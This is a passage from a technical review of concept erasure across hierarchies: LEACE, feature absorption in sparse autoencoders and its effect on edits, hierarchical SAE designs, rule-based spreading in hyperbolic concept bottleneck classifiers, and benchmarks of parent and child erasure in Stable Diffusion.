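| Gender in biographies | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 55.9% | 150 of 768 |
| Gender of words, three-way | 33.3% | 100.0% | 81.1% | 36.3% | 125 of 300 |

LEACE barely affected the first two labels. When its inventors tested it on BERT representations of the same biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to chance. A developer could therefore conclude that the same edit worked or failed, depending on the classifier.

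The three-way word label resembles the example of unlike subtypes, since words are labeled male, female or neutral by their position along a single gender direction. LEACE was given the full three-way label, but a nonlinear classifier still recovered it 81.1% of the time, so using child labels is not enough to prevent recovery by such a classifier.

Density matching brings recovery close to chance, but it removes far more than k − 1 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting a person's occupation from their biography fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, whereas LEACE alone left it at 79.8%. For tweets, accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. The method could use child labels, but Saillenfest and Lemberger didn't test it on a hierarchy. If it matched the distributions of fraud and benign text perfectly, a parent label would be enough to hide fraud as a whole. The subtypes could still differ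 from one another, as long as benign text spread over the same region.

These recovery rates overstate how much of the remaining information a frozen language model would use. The classifiers were trained on the edited hidden states, but the model's later layers were trained on unedited ones and may not respond to the remaining traces. The rates are more relevant to someone who can train on the edited hidden states or fine-tune the model.

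### The missing comparison

A brief search found no experiment that erases a parent label and, separately, its child labels from the same hidden states and then tests for both levels. Only the derivation therefore supports the asymmetry between the two levels.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, score how well a probe can recover a concept, erase another concept with LEACE, and record what proportion of the score is lost. In the four-word model, with squared error as the loss, erasing mammal removes a third of the score for dog. Erasing dog alone also removes a third of the score for mammal, but erasing the three-way label "dog, cat or neither" removes all of it. Pont and Garth often average the figures for the two directions, which would hide this difference.

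A first test could use the same word vectors as Saillenfest and Lemberger. Merging the male and female words into one class, "gendered", would create a parent concept whose two children lie on opposite sides of the neutral words. Male and female words should then be much easier to tell apart after LEACE with the merged label than after LEACE with all three labels.

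## Sparse autoencoders and edits that follow a hierarchy

Erasing a parent concept through its children requires labelled text for every child. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn directions from unlabelled hidden states, so a developer could in principle remove the concept of fraud by switching off the latents that represent it. However, ordinary SAE training favours parent latents that stay off when a child's latent fires. Newer designs build parent and child relations into the SAE, and one image classifier uses a rule to pass edits from parents to children. Most experiments on these designs measure how well they represent concepts, and few test edits.

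### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into a list of latents z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a latent fires when its activation is above zero. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. SAEs usually have far more latents than a hidden state has entries. Those Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per layer.

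Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σz

A larger λ makes fewer latents fire. Instead of using this penalty, TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. Both methods are meant to explain each hidden state with a few latents that people can understand. Researchers usually name a latent based on the texts on which it fires most strongly, so they don't see the texts on which it should have fired but did not.

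To switch off a latent, one subtracts its contribution from the hidden state:

h ← h − z_i d_i

Here z_i is the latent's activation and d_i is its decoder vector. Switching off the latent differs from ablating the direction d_i, which removes the hidden state's whole component along d_i. If the latent did not fire, switching it off changes nothing.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave absorption its name and showed how the penalty on latents produces it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, one for what all mammals share and one for what is particular to dogs. Text about mammals in general has the hidden state (1, 0), and text about dogs has (1, 1). Two different SAEs can rebuild both perfectly:

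| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal latent: encoder weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Mammal latent: decoder vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog latent: encoder weights | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dog latent: decoder vector | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mammal and dog latents on general mammal text | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Mammal and dog latents on dog text | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

With full absorption, the dog latent's decoder vector includes the mammal component and the mammal latent no longer fires on dogs, so dog text needs one latent instead of two. If 5% of the text is about dogs and 20% is about other mammals, the average sum of the two latents' activations falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues proved that, within this family of solutions, the penalty falls linearly as absorption increases, with no added reconstruction error.

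They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only alongside another.

Absorption was partial when the parent feature varied in strength or when the child feature sometimes occurred without it. In the first case, the parent's latent still fired alongside the child's, but typically at about 0.22 instead of 1. In the second, the child occurred alone 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fell to 0.67 when both were present.

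The second feature in that last test is not strictly a child of the first, because it can occur without it. A latent that absorbs part of another may therefore belong to a concept that merely overlaps with the other's. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In these terms, a child's set lies wholly inside its parent's, while an overlapping concept's set lies partly outside. They also note that the hierarchy among the latents' sets need not match the hierarchy that people have in mind. Absorption between latents is therefore not a safe way to identify a concept's children for an edit.

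### What absorption does to an edit

The example with two entries shows which edits absorption affects. The table gives the hidden state for dog text, originally (1, 1), after each edit:

| Edit | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the mammal latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Switch off the dog latent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ablate the mammal latent's decoder vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

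With full absorption, switching off the mammal latent has no effect on dog text, so coverage fails. Switching off the dog latent acts like ablating the whole dog vector, including its mammal component, so the edit's effects aren't contained. In the SAE without absorption, switching off the dog latent removes only the difference vector.

Absorption has changed which inputs activate the mammal latent but not its decoder vector, so ablating that vector or steering with it works equally well in both SAEs. The gap in coverage is therefore a problem for edits that depend on a latent's activation, and for monitors that raise an alarm when a latent fires. A developer who has found a good parent latent could avoid the gap by using its decoder vector as an ordinary concept direction. This assumes that the vector is as clean as in the example, which may not hold in real SAEs.

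For instance, an SAE might have a fraud latent that fires on Ponzi schemes and fake invoices, and a separate phishing latent that has absorbed the fraud component of phishing emails. Switching off the fraud latent would then leave phishing untouched.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, where the right answer is always known. The parent concept was the first letter of a word, and the children were individual words. The argument only requires that the parent apply whenever the child does, and "short" always starts with S, even though it is not a kind of S in the way that a dog is a kind of mammal.

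In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent appeared to represent "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It did not fire on "short", although a linear probe on the same hidden state detected the S and the model could spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

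Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's decoder vector, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. Switching off the child latent had therefore damaged the parent concept, as expected from the two-entry example. This is direct evidence about an edit, but it covers only one word.

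Chanin and colleagues then measured how often absorption occurs across letters and SAEs. They counted a case only if no latent for the letter fired, the probe still recognised the letter, and one other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs where fewer latents fired at once. The count is probably too low, because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's component.

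No SAE detected first letters as well as the linear probe. Letter latents in the sparsest SAEs tended to miss many words but rarely fired on the wrong ones, while those in the least sparse SAEs tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often.

Combining latents does not always help either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied groups of latents that count as active only when every member fires. They proved that such a group can isolate a concept exactly only if no other inputs fall inside the convex hull of the concept's inputs. Suppose two kinds of phishing, fake bank alerts and fake delivery notices, lie at +2 and −2 on some axis, and investment fraud lies at 0. Any group that fires on both kinds of phishing must then fire on investment fraud too. Two separate latents could still pick out the two kinds, and a developer could switch off both to target all phishing, but this requires knowing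 that both belong to phishing, which is the information a hierarchy supplies.

### When children collapse into their parent

The word "absorption" also has a nearly opposite meaning. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the case where an SAE represents apples, bananas and pears with a single fruit direction and no separate latents. An edit to that direction would affect all three child concepts, but no edit could change apple without affecting banana.

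They worked out when this collapse is the cheaper solution. In their model, each active child contributes the parent's direction v plus its own remainder r, scaled by α. With k children active at once, the hidden state is

x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

Each active latent costs λ, whatever its strength. Using one latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs λk. Using only the parent costs λ for the latent and α²k in reconstruction error, because the remainders are missing. The parent alone is cheaper when

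λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the boundary is 2 for two active children and 1.5 for three, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. With one active child there is no boundary, because the child's latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as the parent's and leaves no error. The formula therefore doesn't predict that dog and cat will collapse if each passage is about only one of them. It applies better to siblings that occur together, such as phishing and investment fraud in the same email.

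Zhang, Yuan and colleagues checked the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α. The penalty at which the parent solution began to have the lower loss for half the samples was always within 6% of the prediction. This check compared the calculated losses of the two solutions, so it tests the approximation for mixed data more than what SAEs learn. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions all had families of 16 children, where the SAE kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's remainders.

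They next tested families of nouns from WordNet in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder vectors matched the parent than its children, and compared this gap with the ordering the theory predicts. The correlations, adjusted for family size, were −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families they were −0.61 and −0.91, and they did not appear in groups of randomly chosen siblings.

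The new families make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the first sample, but a change of measure weakens the evidence somewhat. The researchers had preregistered a different measure, which turned out to depend mostly on family size. They developed the replacement on the first set of families, with a different version for each layer, and fixed it before scoring the new ones. The theory also assumes that sibling concepts occur together, which WordNet siblings such as apple and banana need not do.

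Unlike most work on SAE hierarchies, the study included a steering test. Adding the parent's direction at layer 6 made the model favour the correct parent category, subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had much smaller effects. Adding a child's direction produced the same median shift as adding the parent's, which is unsurprising because a child's vector contains its parent's. So the test gives no evidence that choosing the parent's direction improves control over the parent category. It measured only the parent category, so it does not show whether a child's direction favoured that child over its siblings.

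### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* bases its design on Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for corgi is the vector for dog plus a vector for what is specific to corgis. A top-level sparse autoencoder (SAE) has latents for general concepts, and each of these latents has its own small SAE for the more specific concepts under it. The small SAE runs only if its parent latent is among the few that fire, and it keeps only its most active latent.

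This gating prevents a child latent from fully absorbing its parent. For example, the corgi latent can fire only when the dog latent does. A separate top-level latent could still absorb the dog feature, because nothing requires every breed's latent to be a child of the dog latent.

The training loss also discourages absorption by penalizing, at a tenth of the weight, whatever the top-level latents fail to rebuild without their children. In the two-entry example, the mammal latent alone rebuilds dog text (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1, compared with 2 if it did not fire.

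With this design, setting a parent's latent to zero before the gate also switches off its children, so a developer doesn't have to list them. On dog text, the edit would subtract both the mammal component and the dog component. This is closer to ablating the children's span than to ablating the parent's vector, and the earlier calculations suggest that it is the better way to remove a parent. But this prediction is based on the architecture, and none of the study's three research questions concerns steering or erasure.

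*Tree SAE* also lets a child latent fire only when its parent does, but it applies this rule over several levels. It is stricter than the usual test about which latents count as parent and child. In its case studies, one latent with no clear meaning passed the usual test as a parent of many others because it fired on about 20% of all tokens. Another, which fired mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" because it happened to fire weakly on those words.

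The paper's reconstruction condition excludes such pairs. It scores a pair by

score = min(t·d_child, t·d_parent)

Here d_child and d_parent are the two decoder vectors, and t is the child's true direction, estimated with a linear probe that detects when the child's latent fires. The score is high only if both vectors point towards the child concept. In the two-entry example, the true dog direction, scaled to length one, is (0.71, 0.71). The mammal vector (1, 0) and the difference vector (0, 1) both have a dot product of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. For the time and politics latents, the parent's dot product is much lower, and so is the score.

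The condition does not detect absorption. If the dog latent has absorbed mammal, its decoder vector points exactly along the true dog direction, and the score is still 0.71. Tree SAE relies on gating and training to deal with absorption. Its loss adds up the errors left by the first level alone, the first two levels together, and so on, which pushes parent latents to account for as much as they can. During training, Tree SAE also moves child latents that have stopped firing to parents that need more children.

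In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) start from a supplied hierarchy and describe an image by a path through it, such as animal, mammal, cat. Their dictionary contains difference vectors instead of whole concept vectors. They point out that with whole vectors, the sparsest description of a cat picture would be just "cat". The same incentive toward sparsity produces absorption. Difference vectors remove this incentive, because the vector for cat minus mammal cannot describe a cat without the vectors above it in the hierarchy.

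*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) applies a gated SAE to image classifiers that predict a set of concepts and then use them to choose a class. The method needs labels only for the top-level concepts, and the SAE finds two levels below them, such as apple and red apple. A person can then correct any concept, and the correction can spread upwards, so telling the classifier that a picture contains a red apple also tells it that there is an apple. A correction that marks a concept as absent should spread downwards instead, because a picture with no apples has no red apples. It shouldn't spread upwards, since there may still be green apples when there are no red ones.

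The table summarises what each design achieved and what its experiments measured:

| Design | Main reported result | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics* | Better reconstruction than a TopK SAE in Gemma-2-2B, with interpretability at least as good | Reconstruction, interpretability, hierarchy |
| *Tree SAE* | More coherent parent–child pairs than earlier SAEs, and better reconstruction than TopK | Reconstruction, interpretability, hierarchy, absorption |
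| Nguyen and colleagues | More accurate recovery of the concepts in an image, with competitive classification | Concept recovery, classification |
| Hill and colleagues | Two levels of discovered concepts, with accuracy at most one percentage point lower than with one level | Concept recovery, classification, edits |

Only Hill and colleagues tested edits. Correcting discovered concepts could raise the classifier's accuracy, but correcting some concepts had no effect or lowered it. These tests do not show whether letting a correction spread through the hierarchy works better than correcting each concept separately.

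### Testing whether an SAE's hierarchy is meaningful

These studies use different measures, which makes their hierarchies hard to compare. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose seven requirements and a way to measure each without labels:

| Requirement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Whether a latent fires on inputs that resemble each other |
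| Hierarchical abstractness | Whether the child's inputs resemble each other more than the parent's do |
| Sibling similarity | Whether the children of one parent fire on similar inputs |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, how often the parent's activation is at least as large as the child's |
| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
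| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child |

Full absorption violates activation implication. The last requirement is meant to detect a milder form, in which the parent's latent still fires but weakens as the child's gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues applied the tests to SAEs trained on images and found that the latents generally offer a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that both forms of absorption systematically reduce their quality.

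The softer form can make edits incomplete. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, when the child was present, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 and the child's at 1.27. Because the parent's latent still fires, the pair passes the test of activation implication. But switching off the parent's latent would remove only about a fifth of the parent's component, because the child's latent supplies the rest.

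Gating does not prevent this, because the gate in both hierarchical SAEs depends only on whether the parent is active, not on how strongly. An edit that switches off the children through the gate would still remove the whole component, but subtracting only the parent's own contribution would leave most of it.

Grandien and colleagues argue that explicit hierarchies would make steering more consistent, because a user could change many related concepts at once. Their seven measures cannot confirm this, since they describe only when latents fire and on what. A high score for activation implication is a reason to expect good coverage of a parent's children, but testing this directly would require editing the parent and measuring the effect on each child.

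### Spreading an edit by rule

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) presents an image classifier that, like those Hill and colleagues used, scores a set of concepts and chooses a class from the scores. When a user suppresses a parent concept, the classifier also explicitly suppresses every concept it identifies as a descendant.

It identifies descendants by their position in hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room for branching than ordinary space has. General concepts lie near the origin and specific ones farther out. Each concept has an entailment cone, which opens away from the origin and should contain the concept's descendants. The angle between the cone's axis and its edge is

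ω = arcsin(2K / (√c · r))

Here r measures how far the concept is from the origin, K is 0.04 and the curvature c is 0.1. Specific concepts therefore have narrower cones.

The angle φ measures how far another concept lies from the cone's axis, as seen from the parent. It is 0° for a concept directly beyond the parent and 90° for one off to the side. The classifier suppresses a concept along with its parent if

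φ < η · ω, with η = 8.62 × (r − 0.09)

The factor η widens the cone because a fixed threshold missed many true descendants of specific concepts. It was fitted to 4,504 pairs of general and specific concepts from WordNet.

These formulas make the rule much looser than the image of a cone suggests. For a general concept with r = 0.3, the cone's angle is 57° and η is 1.8, which gives a limit of 104°. For a more specific concept with r = 0.6, the cone's angle is 25° and η is 4.4, which gives 110°. The limit is nearly the same for all parents, and it admits concepts that lie to the side of the parent or slightly closer to the origin.

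The fit is also weak evidence of how well the rule works. The line for η runs through the middle of the values that true pairs need, so if the pairs scatter evenly around it, about half miss the threshold. The fit used only true pairs, so it did not account for how many unrelated concepts would pass.

### Results of the spreading rule

Uyterlinde and colleagues tested edits on misclassified images. They suppressed concepts that had contributed to the mistake, both in the hyperbolic classifier and in a flat one with the same number of active concepts. Confidence in the wrong class fell faster in the hyperbolic classifier. When they suppressed concepts that were absent from the image, the hyperbolic classifier switched to the correct class for 19% more images than the flat one did.

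This is one of the few comparisons between a hierarchy-aware method and a flat one, but the hyperbolic classifier also scores concepts differently, which could make it more responsive to any edit, whether or not the edit spreads. The only comparison with and without spreading uses a single image of a locker room, which the classifier mistook for a server room. Suppressing "electrical equipment" corrected the answer only when the edit also spread to "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment".

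The researchers also gave the flat classifier a spreading rule based on WordNet, with no measurable benefit. The rule had almost nothing to act on, because WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 concepts for one dataset and 618 of the 1,935 for another, and none of the concepts that contributed most to the mistakes had valid children in it. The result shows that a general-purpose taxonomy can fit the concepts a model uses poorly, but not that spreading fails when the taxonomy fits.

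A fairer test would keep the same hyperbolic classifier and vary only the list of descendants, comparing no spreading, spreading by the rule, and spreading to an equal number of randomly chosen concepts. The random list is needed because suppressing more concepts will often change a wrong answer, even if they are unrelated to the parent.

On a dataset of scenes, at the setting used for the main experiments, a parent concept was active in only 54% of the cases where its child was, compared with 43% for the flat classifier. The paper nevertheless calls its concept scores hierarchically consistent by construction. The missing parents have an effect similar to absorption, since a monitor for "building" would miss many images in which "school" is active.

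The spreading rule has an advantage here over switching off a single SAE latent. Because it depends on where the concepts lie, suppressing "building" can still suppress "school" in an image where "building" is not active. A developer could add a similar rule to an ordinary SAE by keeping a list of child latents and switching them off along with the parent. If the children had absorbed the parent, this would cover the images where a child latent fires but the parent latent does not.

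### Wrong links and concepts with two parents

Errors in a hierarchy carry over to edits that follow it. If a link is missing, the edit doesn't reach the child concept or anything below it. If each link has a 90% chance of being present, independently of the others, an edit at the top reaches on average 90% of concepts one level down but only 73% three levels down. A false link spreads the edit to concepts it should leave alone, as in the *Tree SAE* example, where an edit to time would also affect politics.

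A link in the hierarchy can also point the wrong way. In the locker room example, the rule treated "technical equipment" as a descendant of "electrical equipment", although "technical equipment" is arguably the broader category. Suppressing "technical equipment" still helped to correct the answer, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the hierarchy is right. A reversed link could also cause an edit to remove a whole branch when the user meant to remove one child. Uyterlinde and colleagues did not test how errors in the hierarchy affect edits.

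Some concepts have two parents even in a correct hierarchy. For example, a sham investment email can also be phishing. Tree SAE gives each latent only one parent, so if the latent for such emails is under phishing, switching off investment fraud will not switch it off. The hierarchical SAE could learn a copy under each parent, but switching off one parent would leave the other copy active. If investment fraud and phishing are instead both children of a general fraud latent, the hierarchical SAE would keep only the stronger child and represent the email as one kind or the other.

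Grandien and colleagues allow a concept to have several parents, and in the hyperbolic classifier a concept can lie within the limits of more than one parent. The rule then suppresses the concept when the developer suppresses any of its parents. This gives good coverage if all the parents are hazards. But lessons on recognising scam emails might fall under both phishing and security training, and a developer who suppresses phishing would lose them too. Requiring that every parent be suppressed would protect the lessons, but it would also spare the sham investment email when the developer suppresses only phishing. The right rule depends on whether the developer wants to keep the other parent, which the hierarchy alone does not determine.

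## Erasing a parent concept from image generators

When researchers erase a parent concept such as "vehicle" from a text-to-image generator, prompts for its children, such as "car", usually still produce vehicles. A classifier can test for this fairly directly by checking whether a picture shows a car. But most tests of hierarchy-aware erasure in these generators concern removing many children efficiently while keeping their parent.

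### How an edit reaches the image

Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its text embedding. At every step, layers called cross-attention mix the embeddings into the hidden states of the emerging image:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V W_o, with K = T W_k and V = T W_v

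T holds the text embeddings, Q comes from the image, d is the dimension of the vectors, and the W matrices are learned. The softmax sets the weight of each token for each part of the image, and V holds the information that each token contributes.

Many erasure methods change W_k and W_v or add small trained layers nearby. Two of them, UCE and ESD, start from the target's name. UCE calculates new matrices that give the target's embedding the output of another concept, such as an empty prompt, while keeping the outputs of a list of protected concepts unchanged. ESD retrains the model so that its outputs with and without the target in the prompt differ less.

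A simplified edit shows why this need not affect the target's children. Write W for one of the matrices, v for the embedding of "vehicle" and e for the embedding of an empty prompt. The smallest change to W that gives "vehicle" the output of the empty prompt is

W′ = W + (We − Wv) vᵀ / (v·v)

Suppose the embedding of "car" is v + r, where r is particular to cars and orthogonal to v. The edited matrix then gives

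W′(v + r) = We + Wr

The edit replaces the vehicle part and leaves Wr, which may be enough to draw a car. Similarly, ablating the whole mammal vector in the four-word model left "dog" as the most probable word. Real text embeddings may not split this cleanly. If "car" has a smaller component along "vehicle", the edit changes "car" even less.

### Erasing "vehicle" and asking for a car

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, which tests erasure across a hierarchy. The benchmark sorts 79 everyday objects from a standard set of labelled photographs into 11 parent categories. Each object has 64 prompts, which cover the object alone ("car") and every combination with a size, a colour and a material (such as "small red wooden car"), for a total of 5,056 prompts.

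They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each model. To test coverage, they erased a parent category, prompted the edited model for its children and their attribute variants, and checked whether the images still showed the parent. The table gives the results when they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to pick the best match for each image from the names of the parent categories.

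| Erased parent | Number of children | Parent present before | Parent present after, across six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8 | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 10 | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Food | 10 | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Furniture | 6 | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Outdoor | 5 | 91.0% | 88.9–93.3% |
| Appliance | 5 | 91.0% | 87.8–91.0% |
| Sports | 10 | 88.3% | 81.0–84.8% |
| Electronic | 6 | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
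| Accessory | 5 | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 7 | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 7 | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on prompts for particular vehicles. In seven of the eleven categories, every method left the parent concept in more than 80% of the images. Saha and colleagues used three models that answer questions about images to recheck four of the methods, and found vehicles in 89–97% of cases.

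These figures are averages over children, but the average for vehicles is too high for any one of the eight to have been removed completely. Each vehicle has the same number of prompts, so losing one would have limited the average to 87.5%. The average of about 60% for kitchen items could mean either that all seven appear less often or that two no longer appear and the others mostly still do.

The category names may also explain part of the drop for kitchen and indoor items. "Kitchen" names a room as well as a class of utensils, so erasing it might remove worktops and stoves from the background of a picture of a fork. A checker looking for "kitchen" might then miss the fork. This can't fully explain the drop, because "outdoor" also describes a place and its figures barely changed.

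The only evidence that the edits suppressed the parents' own names is a set of example images. In these, none of the edited models generated food for the prompt "food", but all of them generated a pizza for "a large pizza".

The methods worked much better when the prompt contained the erased word. When Saha and colleagues erased an object such as "car" and tested its 64 prompts, the object appeared in 23–34% of images, compared with 93% before. Those prompts all contain the word "car", whereas prompts such as "car" and "small red car" don't contain the name of the parent concept, "vehicle". This suggests that the edits depend more on a concept's name than on its meaning. Even when the prompt contained the name, erasure weakened as more words were added to it. After one edit, for example, "bird" no longer produced birds, but "red bird" still did.

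Results also varied widely around the average for objects. After erasure with SPM, forks still appeared in 21% of images and teddy bears in 86%. But the unedited model drew a recognisable fork in only 37% of images and a teddy bear in 97%, so some objects seem easy to erase simply because the model seldom drew them in the first place.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Containment was poor too. After erasure, the models drew concepts that should have survived in only 53–67% of cases, down from 92%. UCE preserved the most and SPM the least. The losses were largest for the concepts closest to the target. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup" with four of the methods, cups appeared in 8–10% of images, and the rate for wine glasses, a sibling concept under "kitchen", fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

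Erasing "cup" harms wine glasses while erasing "vehicle" spares cars, which may be partly because the check for wine glasses is stricter. A car that turns into a van still passes as a vehicle, but a wine glass that turns into a tumbler no longer counts as a wine glass. The gap between the two results therefore overstates how much less the parent edit altered the images.

Saha and colleagues also found that attributes moved from erased objects to surviving ones. When a prompt named two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, the surviving object took on that attribute in 52–61% of images, compared with 35% before erasure. For example, a model that has lost the concept "bench" may respond to "a wooden bench and a bird" by drawing a wooden bird. When erasure failed, the model's attention to the target word tended to spread over irrelevant parts of the image.

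A second benchmark shows less of this damage. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, which tests how erasure affects related concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With UCE, scores for visually similar concepts fell only from 85% to 83%, although one would expect more damage to these than to the average concept in Saha and colleagues' test. Both figures come from CLIP, so the choice of concepts and the wording of the prompts probably matter a lot.

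### Parents and children in EraseBench

EraseBench labels one set of concepts "subset-superset", but this set mostly tests siblings. For example, Amara and colleagues erase "goldfish" and then ask for a guppy. The real parent–child cases are in another set, which they call paraphrases. These include beagle and poodle for dog, grizzly and polar bear for bear, and tarantula and black widow for spider. The set covers ten erased concepts with three paraphrases each, but some paraphrases, such as "kitten" for cat, are closer to synonyms or young animals than to kinds.

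The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept. The last column covers similar concepts that the generator should still be able to produce, such as wolf and fox after dog is erased.

| Method | Erased concept | Paraphrases, mostly children | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
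| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |

Every method suppressed the erased concept more than its paraphrases, so coverage was again incomplete. But it was far better than in Saha and colleagues' test of parent categories, where MACE, AdvUnlearn and ESD left vehicles in 92–94% of images. Among the methods in both tests, those three had the lowest figures in this one.

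The names of the child concepts probably explain some of this difference. Half of the thirty paraphrases, such as "polar bear", "house mouse" and "bumblebee", contain the erased word, but "car" and "bicycle" don't contain "vehicle". The parent concepts also differ in breadth. A beagle and a poodle look much more alike than a bicycle and an aeroplane, so an edit that removes the typical look of a dog can affect both breeds. Comparing "beagle" with "polar bear" would help separate these explanations, but the published averages combine their results.

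UCE had the worst coverage and the best containment, which is consistent with a trade-off between the two, but Receler doesn't fit that pattern. It left only 20% of the paraphrases unerased, about half as many as MACE or AdvUnlearn, and harmed similar concepts about as much as they did. Receler adds small layers after cross-attention and trains them against adversarial prompts, which are inputs tuned to make the model draw the erased concept. Amara and colleagues suggest that this training helps it generalise, but AdvUnlearn also trains against adversarial prompts, so they can't be the only reason. Neither method uses a hierarchy, which means a flat method with better training can close much of the gap in coverage.

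Explicitly protecting the neighbours weakens the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added concepts such as tiger and panther to the list to retain, the pictures of these animals improved but still had some distortions. As the list grew, cats gradually reappeared, because cats and tigers share much of their appearance and preserving tigers also preserves some features of cats.

### Erasing variants one by one

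If erasing a parent concept by name leaves its children intact, a developer can erase the children instead. For linear erasure, the covariance argument guarantees that removing a full set of child labels also removes the parent. Cross-attention edits have no such guarantee, so developers need to test whether the strategy works in an image generator.

Saha and colleagues ran a similar test on single objects, each with 63 attribute variants such as "red couch" and "large couch". They erased the variants either all at once or one after another, then checked whether the model still drew the object. Erasing them one after another worked better. Models kept drawing couches and teddy bears even when a single edit covered all 63 variants. After successive edits, no model drew a teddy bear, although the two edited with RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch.

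This is only indirect evidence for erasing down a taxonomy. "Red couch" is narrower than "couch", but it isn't a kind of couch the way a car is a kind of vehicle. Every variant also contains the word "couch", so all 63 successive edits target that word. Erasing the eight vehicles would target eight different names, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would also disable the word "vehicle" or an unlisted child such as "tram". The comparison also measured only how often the target appeared. Repeated edits may have done more overall damage to the model, which would make any object appear less often.

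Amara and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to using a hierarchy. They erased a concept alone, with its paraphrases, or with unrelated concepts, then scored images of related concepts that should have survived. A higher score means fewer visible distortions. Erasing the concept with its paraphrases scored 78.3%, compared with 71.4% for erasing it with unrelated concepts and 71.9% for erasing it alone. The result for unrelated concepts shows that the benefit did not come just from erasing more things. They also report that including the paraphrases eliminated the target more effectively, but the scores they give measure image quality, so they are better evidence of a gain in containment than of one in coverage.

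Erasing more concepts usually does more harm. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used MACE to erase 10 objects and then 20. Recognition of the objects that should have survived fell from 93% to 80%. Erasing many child concepts can also damage their parent, even though erasing a parent mostly spares its children. In the paper's examples, several methods could no longer draw a coherent "person" after erasing 30 celebrities.

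### Grouping children under a shared parent

Tu and colleagues designed their own method to prevent that damage. It aims to erase the child concepts and keep the parent, so their experiments don't test erasing a parent. The method uses the hierarchy to determine which concepts share an edit and which directions the edit must avoid.

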